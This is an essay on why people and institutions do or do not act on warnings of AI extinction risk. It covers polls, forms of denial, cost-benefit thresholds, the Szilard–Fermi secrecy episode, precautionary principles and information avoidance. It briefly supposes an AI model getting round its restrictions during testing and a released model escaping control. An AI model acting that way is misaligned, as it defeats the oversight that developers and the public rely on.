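# Acting on unwelcome evidence about AI risk: what gets in the way and what helps

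## How a warning can be believed and still change nothing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some of the people who build the most capable AI models think AI poses such a risk, as do some philosophers and computer scientists, who have argued this for more than a decade. Other scholars think the danger is remote, or that talking about it distracts from the harms AI already causes.

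People and institutions can accept a warning about AI risk and carry on as before. They can also make the similar error of being alarmed by weak evidence. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied both errors in other settings, such as medical testing, climate change and industrial accidents. The response to AI became a new case for them in September 2026.

### The warnings of September 2026

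On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why on the social platform X. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

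Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an essay on the public's reaction, quotes his estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans as "more than ten per cent within the next decade".

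Little of this was new. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the writer Philip Ball points to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to years of similar warnings since. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time, though, the warning spread widely, and Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He also told Axios that he had left two months before his equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain if the company's valuation rose.

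### What "more than ten per cent" means

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Nobody can calculate it the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, because there are no past cases to count. It still has a definite meaning. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% thinks it is just as likely as drawing a red ball blind from a bag of 100 balls, ten of them red, and Hubinger thinks it is more likely than that.

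Two well-informed people can hold different subjective probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake. A single outcome can't refute an estimate of 10% either. Forecasters can check such estimates over a long run of predictions, since about one in ten of the events a person gave 10% should occur, but no such run is possible for extinction. An outsider can still test the same person's forecasts on nearer questions, such as what next year's models will be able to do, and examine the reasons behind the number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview that Ball describes. His view adds some weight, but less than a second measurement would, because the two men have been reading much the same arguments.

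### What people told pollsters

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

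Older polls show where opinion stood before Coxon resigned. YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample about the end of the human race. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports results from early summer. The YouGov survey for Yahoo that SmarterArticles relies heavily on dates from October 2025, so its often-quoted 53% cannot be a reaction to anything said in September 2026.

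| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely | SmarterArticles |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely | The Argument |
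| Public First for POLITICO, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How large the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The three results from 2026 range from 27% to 73%, and wording could account for most of the spread. A voter who agrees with Hubinger and puts the chance a little above 10% might well tell Public First that the risk is moderate or significant, tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, all without contradicting herself. Questions about concern are the hardest to interpret because they mix how probable a person thinks an outcome is with how bad it would be, so someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may still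 be very concerned.

SmarterArticles takes the POLITICO figures as evidence that the warnings changed minds, but Public First has no matching result from before September for comparison. Polls on the pace of AI development allow a fairer comparison, and they show hardly any change. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two polls are only roughly comparable because Pew also offered the answer "not sure", which 16% chose.

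The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

### What people did

SmarterArticles concludes that "nothing happened," but neither of its two main pieces of evidence supports this. The first is a march past the London offices of AI companies, billed as the largest protest yet about AI safety, which drew around 300 people. It took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned. The second is that AI does not appear in Gallup's survey of what worries Americans. Gallup asked in March about sixteen set categories, and AI was not one of them, so the survey could not have measured worry about AI.

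The same essay also records much that did happen. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea. Two members of Congress formally unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, though they had announced it five days before Coxon's post. Coxon told the BBC that former colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted at the time that AI stocks had fallen. So the claim is false of companies, legislators and investors, though it may be closer to the truth for the general public.

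The best evidence about the public comes from The Argument's poll, which asked the same people how likely they thought extinction from AI was and which issues mattered most to them. While 27% thought extinction likely, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all respondents, left AI out of their top two. This poll also predates the warnings, and with only two issues to name, a voter with medical bills might reasonably choose health care and the cost of living.

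Commentators often cite a further contrast, between what people think of AI and how much they use it, but use is a poor test of belief. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, 57% said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, yet the share who use tools such as ChatGPT had risen from 48% to 56% since December. Gizmodo (2026) called this cognitive dissonance. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) likewise found that 48% of daily users were worried about the technology. But one person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and has no measurable effect on the odds of extinction, so someone who took Hubinger's estimate entirely seriously could keep drafting emails with Claude.

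### Why belief and conduct come apart

Giving a survey answer doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, and some answers may express a mood or party loyalty more than an expectation about the world. The Yahoo poll may be an example. Besides the 53% who thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, as Android Central reported. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the sample must have called both likely. The two answers are not strictly contradictory, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still kill them, but the overlap suggests that many respondents judged each statement separately and had no settled picture of the future. If so, there is less of a gap between belief and action to explain, because those respondents never quite held the belief.

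Others may sincerely believe a warning, but too weakly to act on it until an event prompts them. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls taken before the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little indication of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans.

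A third possibility is that people believe the warning but see nothing useful they can do. A frightened voter might look for a party to support, but Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI. When pollsters propose a specific measure, many people support it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and Public First found that 48% favored pausing development while 31% favored continuing. Research on fear and efficacy (the belief that an action would work and that one can take it) makes this explanation plausible in general.

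However, saying in a survey that you support a policy takes little effort, so these results cannot separate the third explanation from the first. Observing how people behave when acting becomes easy would separate them. People who lacked only a means to act should use one as soon as it appears, unlike people who were expressing a mood. For now, the figures support at most a mixture of explanations in unknown proportions.

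### Denial and disagreement

In *States of Denial* (2001), a study of how people and governments live with knowledge of atrocities, the sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three forms of denial. In literal denial, a person rejects the fact. An executive hears that a model under test got round its restrictions and denies it without opening the logs. In interpretive denial, the person accepts the fact but changes its meaning. The executive agrees that the model did it but files the episode as a software bug that can be patched, because anything worse might require a delay. In implicatory denial, the person accepts both the fact and its meaning but rejects what they imply for their own conduct. The executive says that AI may well kill everyone, and the next morning approves the release on the usual schedule without ever having considered whether that danger should affect the decision.

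When people see that majorities fear AI but no crowds are protesting in the street, they suspect implicatory denial. That suspicion is hard to prove, because conduct seldom reveals the reasoning behind it. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Either choice could come from honest thought about where a worried researcher does the most good, or just as easily from avoiding that question.

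Some people reject the extinction story for reasons other than denial. Ball, for example, objects to the authority given to the people who build AI. He argues that the public has grown up on stories about intelligent machines, political debate has few means of criticising technologists, and the industry has cultivated a myth of genius. As a result, journalists treat AI's builders as experts on what it will do to humanity and hardly ask where their claims come from. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has complained about "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. The objection is sound, since being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity. Anyone who believed in a 10% risk only because insiders do should lower the figure after reading Ball. But his argument has less force against someone who was persuaded by the observed behaviour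 of AI systems.

According to SmarterArticles, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that Terminator scenarios are a large distraction from real issues. Lennard similarly writes that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms already under way, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. This argument about where attention should go also seems to rest on a judgement of probability. Few people would call a greater than 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade a distraction, so a critic who does presumably thinks the chance is far lower. One can argue for that estimate, and evidence could count against it.

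Suspicion of motive is a weaker reason to dismiss a warning. In the POLITICO poll, 26% thought that AI leaders issue such warnings as marketing, while about half thought them sincere, though a sincere warning can still be wrong. Coxon gave up equity, which counts against a financial motive in his own case but is not evidence about the companies' motives.

Denial and disagreement therefore differ in how a person reached a view and in what would change it. The same test applies to people who are alarmed. From here on, "clear-eyed" describes someone whose beliefs would have moved the other way if the evidence had, and who acts in line with those beliefs. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance and is waiting for the result of a safety test that seems equally likely to alarm or reassure them. If an alarming result would raise their estimate to 14%, a reassuring one has to lower it to 6%,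 because the two possible estimates must average out to the current one. Someone who would go up to 14% on bad news and stay at 10% on good news should already be at 12%. People who treat every incident as proof of doom and every quiet month as a sign that it is still coming are no longer learning from either, and neither are people who find a reason to dismiss the risk each time.

Acting on a warning takes longer than believing it, and people can stop at many points in between. They have to judge whether the stated probability is high enough to justify doing anything, look at painful evidence, grasp how fast the technology is changing, and keep the matter in mind through months when nothing visible happens. Most of them belong to groups whose members are watching one another for a cue, and to organisations that may mistake a lucky escape for proof of safety or fail to pass bad news up to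 their leaders. A company or government then has to decide whether to act, and if it never agreed beforehand what would make it act, it will have to argue about that during the emergency.

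## How likely a catastrophe must be before acting makes sense

Whether Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% justifies acting depends as much on the proposed action as on the danger. Economists usually approach the question by comparing expected losses (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability).

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. An action costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without the action, the expected loss is pL. With it, the probability falls to p(1 − r), so the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, plus the cost c. Acting is better when

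c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to c < prL.

Dividing by rL shows that acting makes sense when p is greater than c/(rL). If an action costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Each action has its own threshold, so a person can sensibly support a cheap safety test and oppose a ban based on the same estimate of the danger.

Applying the rule to human lives requires a unit for L. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, currently about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a programme would cut it by a tenth, the programme is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $10,000, to each person. That is about 12% of a year's US GDP per head, or a little over 1% of GDP a year for ten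 years. At a 10% risk, the same programme would be worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. The method is less reliable at that scale, because the $10 million figure comes from the small sums people pay to avoid small risks.

### How much to spend on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a fuller version of this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. In his model, a typical person lives through one dangerous period and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. This person is selfish and puts no value on future generations. Spending has diminishing returns, and no amount of it removes all the risk.

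The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, Jones finds the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one.

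Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. It was zero in 33% of runs, mostly where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told Gilson that a 1% probability is enough to justify economically large measures.

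But the baseline result doesn't pass the threshold rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, and Jones values the life a person will have left after the decade at about 120 years of income. The protection is worth 0.0033 × 120, or 0.4 years of income, a quarter of what it costs. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to calculate the fall in risk from ten years of spending, but the cost from only one year of lost consumption. With all ten years of lost consumption included, the first dollar of spending pays for itself only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The simulations use the same equations, so their 8.1% average is probably too high as well.

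People who think the risk is fairly large still have a reason to spend heavily. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and either is large enough. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would be worth it only if it removed more than 8% of the risk. Jones's baseline implies that it would remove about 3%.

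Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers a second estimate. Even with a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But this figure comes from comparing a world that has the risk with one that doesn't, so it applies only to an action that removes all of the risk (r = 1). No such action is available, and a measure that removes a tenth of the risk would justify giving up much less.

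### Acting now or waiting for a sign

The threshold rule compares acting with never acting. In practice the alternative to acting now is usually to carry on and see whether the danger becomes clearer. Suppose that, if the threat is real, a clear sign of it appears in time with probability q, and that acting then works as well as acting now. Suppose also that there are no false alarms. A person who waits faces three cases:

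- The threat isn't real, with probability 1 − p. Waiting costs nothing.
- The threat is real and the sign appears, with probability pq. The person pays c and still bears the remaining expected loss, (1 − r)L.
- The threat is real and no sign appears in time, with probability p(1 − q). The person bears the whole of L.

Adding these up gives an expected cost of pqc + pL − pqrL. Acting now costs c + pL − prL. Waiting is better when its cost is lower:

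pqc + pL − pqrL < c + pL − prL, which simplifies to c(1 − pq) > p(1 − q)rL.

The left side is what the person saves by waiting, since they avoid c unless the sign appears, which happens with probability pq. The right side is the protection they lose by not acting now, when the threat is real and no sign comes.

With c = 1, L = 1,000, r = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the condition becomes 1 − 0.1q > 10(1 − q), so waiting wins only if q is above about 0.91. The same calculation with other values of p and r gives these results:

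| Probability of the threat (p) | Share of risk removed (r) | Waiting wins if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.98 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.99 |

Cutting r from 10% to 2% changes the answer almost exactly as much as cutting p from 10% to 2%. So two people who agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can still disagree sharply about whether to act now, because they disagree about r.

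Assuming that late action works as well as early action favors waiting. If action after the sign removes only 5% of the risk instead of 10%, with the original numbers otherwise unchanged, acting early is better than waiting even if the sign is certain to come. When the sign is certain, waiting is worthwhile only if late action is at least 91% as effective as early action. False alarms would make waiting even less worthwhile.

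Many disputes about AI are disputes about q. People who expect AI to improve gradually, with small accidents before large ones, have reason to think a clear sign will come in time. People who expect AI to speed up AI research have less reason to think so, because the catastrophe could soon follow the sign. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing development, so that society would have "the option to buy time". Building those tools costs far less than a long pause and keeps late action effective, so even someone who favours waiting could support it.

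Other disputes are about r. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, both take the danger seriously but disagree about how much of it a slowdown within the United States would remove. Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and a sequel followed in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads the sequel as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

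In models of a pause, r varies with the assumptions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if countries race and 6.7% if they all comply with a 24-month pause, a reduction of about 92%. Doubling the time that AI takes to advance at full speed, from 18 months to 36, changes those figures to 87% and 26.1%, a reduction of 70%, so the same pause leaves about four times as much risk. The model's builders chose the hazard levels as inputs, so these percentages aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

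A pause may also leave people exposed to systems that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs the benefit of an extra month of safety research, which makes later development safer, against the danger that a company's existing models pose during that month. The extra month is worth taking if existing models are fairly safe and later ones much more dangerous, but pausing the next model helps less if existing ones are dangerous too.

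### Szilard, Fermi and a 10% chance

In January 1939, physicists in the United States learned that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the subject secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard's colleague Isidor Rabi brought him the request at Columbia University.

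Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe how he and Rabi went to ask Fermi about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi called it remote and, when Rabi asked what he meant, put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

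Scientists and regulators need different kinds of caution. A scientist who reports a discovery whenever a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true will be wrong nine times out of ten, and other researchers will build on the mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that ordinary science therefore guards mainly against false positives, even if that means missing some real effects. A regulator who wrongly declares a substance safe may do much more harm than one who wrongly restricts it, so many philosophers think regulators should accept more false positives. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, applies this to his own field. He argues that researchers should avoid claims they can't support but still take precautions under uncertainty.

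The two physicists agreed about doing research, and each set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. The test cost so little, and could raise or lower the 10% estimate so much, that it would have been worth running even if the probability had been much lower.

Secrecy was a harder decision, in part because it required Fermi to break the principle that scientists publish their work, and because its effect depended on every capable laboratory joining in. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how close the plan came to working. Leading British physicists agreed to support it and a rival American group promised to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris went ahead and published. The team's April 1939 estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus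 releases led scientists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments.

A year later, secrecy may have made a great difference. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that it could be used to build a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed when George Pegram, the head of his department, made the same request. German scientists wrongly ruled out carbon and never obtained enough of the rare substance they used instead. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

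A single outcome can't show that Fermi's 10% estimate was too low, so none of this proves that Szilard was right in 1939. Fermi could also have accepted Szilard's whole argument about precautions and still rejected the secrecy plan because he expected someone in Paris to publish.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Critics of this approach object that p is an invented number. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no sound basis for choosing.

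Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have answered that people assign probabilities whether they mean to or not. Someone who refuses an action that makes sense if the risk is above 1% is behaving as if the risk were lower than that. Sunstein replies that one could infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices too, and this doesn't make the dogs' estimates reliable. The reply is fair, but the threshold rule doesn't need an exact estimate. A person who can say only that the risk is between 2% and 30% knows that it is above 1%.

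Deciding is difficult when the range of plausible probabilities falls on both sides of the threshold. Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't require probabilities. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an outcome is than the best one available in the same circumstances.

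In the earlier example, L = 1,000 and r = 0.1. If the threat is real, the total loss is c + 900 with action and 1,000 without it, so under maximin, acting is better whenever c is below 100. Under minimax regret, someone who acts against an unreal threat has a regret of c, while someone who ignores a real one has a regret of 100 − c. Acting has the smaller maximum regret whenever c is below 50.

| Rule | Acts if the cost is below | Same as assuming p is |
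|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss, with p = 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Minimax regret | 50 | 50% |
| Maximin | 100 | 100% |

So in this example, a person who refuses to estimate the probability because they say they don't know it, and uses maximin instead, acts as if the catastrophe were certain.

The rules can also recommend different actions when the precaution itself might do harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water, and the lake might die anyway. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, while maximin favours leaving the lake alone because a dead lake with sick animals is the worst outcome. A pause in AI development could have the same structure if it might let a less careful country take the lead.

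*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. A society that spent heavily to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe would have nothing left for dangers that are less extreme but very likely. The rule makes more sense under three conditions that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted from John Rawls: probabilities are unavailable, the worst outcome is unacceptable but realistic, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it. A ban on AI clearly fails the last condition because people would give up enormous benefits, but an independent safety test may meet all three. Sunstein's later essay endorses strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

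Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, is a more practical alternative. Analysts test a few policies against thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions in which each policy fails, and look for one that does tolerably well in most of the futures. For AI, this would probably favour measures that are cheap if the danger is small and easy to expand if it is large. Analysts must still judge which futures to include, so the method reduces the problem of invented numbers but doesn't remove it.

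### Tiny chances of vast losses

If a catastrophe would be bad enough, reducing its risk has a large expected benefit even when the catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. An action that removed a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would save 100,000 lives in expectation, which would seem to justify almost any cost. By the same reasoning, anyone who could describe a sufficiently terrible outcome could demand everybody's money to prevent it.

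Counting only people alive today mostly avoids this problem. Jones's selfish calculation places no value on future generations, yet it still supports large spending at a risk of 5% or 10%. A 10% chance is also far from tiny, and people wear seat belts to protect against much smaller risks.

Someone who does count future generations needs a further safeguard against acting on tiny probabilities. Gardiner's condition that threats be realistic excludes disasters that people can imagine but have no evidence for. When a disaster's probability is one in a billion, it is also hard to know whether an action makes it less or more likely, and an equally tiny chance that the precaution causes it would cancel the whole benefit. Neither reply gives an exact threshold, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

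### The lives that delay would cost

Slowing AI would mean more deaths from disease if AI would otherwise have led to cures sooner. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. These deaths belong in c along with the money.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without it everyone now alive will eventually die of something. Suppose a person expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 400 with it. If they want only to maximise their expected years of life, they should accept any risk of immediate death below 90%. Bostrom's fuller models include progress in safety and give less weight to distant years, but accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in them. In many of these models, the best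 strategy is to move quickly to advanced AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

These models consider only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom told critics in the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, that he would not argue that this is the correct view, only that it may be part of a better one. People who care whether humanity has a future will accept much less risk.

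Economic growth alone is a weaker reason to hurry AI development than the prospect of longer lives. In slides on whether to develop AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, Jones (2025) finds that a society could accept a one-time risk of 33% if each doubling of consumption were always equally valuable. If each doubling matters less as people get richer, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. It rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates.

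On a rough calculation, whether a one-year delay in AI is worth it depends on the risk of extinction, how much of that risk the delay removes, and how many deaths AI would have prevented in that year. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay loses at most about 60 million lives, and only if AI would have ended death altogether. If the risk of extinction is 10% and the delay removes a tenth of it, the delay saves 80 million expected lives among the 8 billion people alive now, so the delay is worth it. If it removes only a twentieth of the risk, it saves 40 million, and the answer depends on how many deaths AI would have prevented. At a 1% risk, a delay that removes a tenth of it saves 8 million.

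### Precaution in both directions

Governments have written a simpler idea, the precautionary principle, into environmental law. It holds roughly that a lack of proof should not stop people from guarding against serious harm. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, is stronger because it calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

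*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that AI's threat to humanity could in theory require precautionary regulation because the science is unsettled. It also notes that opponents cite the same uncertainty as a reason not to regulate. The Rio Declaration's wording rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but leaves open whether a particular measure is cost-effective.

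Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. A strict precautionary rule would stop a company from releasing a powerful model because the model might escape control. It would also stop a government from blocking the release, because the model might have found a treatment for a deadly disease.

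The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to repair the principle with two requirements, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it, and people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. These requirements avoid paralysis by making people state how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, before the principle applies. People are then close to comparing c with prL again, but with rougher numbers.

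A rougher comparison can still favour caution. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who consider a choice between a familiar option and one whose consequences depend heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the harm from the unfamiliar option. It seems reasonable to assume that most surprises would be unpleasant when releasing an untested chemical into a river. This is less obviously true of AI, because some of the surprises might be good, such as cures for diseases.

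The most ambitious precaution under discussion is a global halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to impose one, potentially for decades. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They also admit that a halt would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule. The comparison with nuclear safety is good evidence that societies should make large sacrifices to reduce a 10% risk. But a patient may rightly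 accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery when leaving the disease untreated is worse, so the size of the risk isn't enough to justify a halt. The case also depends on how much of the risk a halt would remove, which depends on whether countries would keep to it for long enough to make superintelligence safe.

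## Avoiding and explaining away unwelcome evidence

People deciding whether to act on a danger need an honest estimate of how large it is. If they avoid unwelcome evidence, or examine it only to find fault, their estimate will probably be wrong, and careful calculation won't correct it. Evidence is unwelcome when accepting it would be painful, embarrassing or against a person's interests. An engineer at an AI company might not welcome a sign that the company's product is dangerous, and someone who has spent ten years warning about AI might not welcome a sign that the product is safe.

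### Why anyone would refuse free information

People sometimes turn down free information, even though in standard economic theory it can't make them worse off, except where ignorance gives them a strategic advantage, as it can in bargaining. In that theory, information is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, and a person can always ignore it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review a large body of research on this behavior. They count a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Skipping an expensive medical test therefore doesn't necessarily count, because the person may be saving money.

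According to *Attention Utility Evidence From Individual Investors*, economists' standard approach to information avoidance is now based on anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread a person feels in advance about what they expect to happen. A belief about the future guides decisions but also feels good or bad in the meantime, so a person may give up some accuracy for comfort.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a colleague offers to show her test results that will settle the question. Her dread would be 0 if she knew the model was safe and 100 if she knew it was dangerous. Right now it is 5. If she looks, she has a 10% chance of going to 100 and a 90% chance of going to 0, so her expected dread is 10. That is twice what she feels now, so she will look only if being able to act on the results is worth more to her than avoiding the extra 5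 points. If uncertainty bothered her more and her dread were already 20, looking would halve the dread she could expect.

This kind of model predicts that people will avoid a diagnosis more when the disease is worse, and won't avoid it at all when the disease is easy to cure. Golman and colleagues report some evidence that fits. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or fading. But models based on a general dislike of disappointment predict far more avoidance than researchers observe. In one experiment, people paid to learn something that could not have affected their decision, presumably out of curiosity.

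### Falling portfolios and Huntington's disease

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, proposed that paying attention to news makes it feel stronger, so investors would check their accounts when they expect good news and avoid them when they expect bad news. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, tested this on daily logins to investors' online accounts in 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5% after the market declined.

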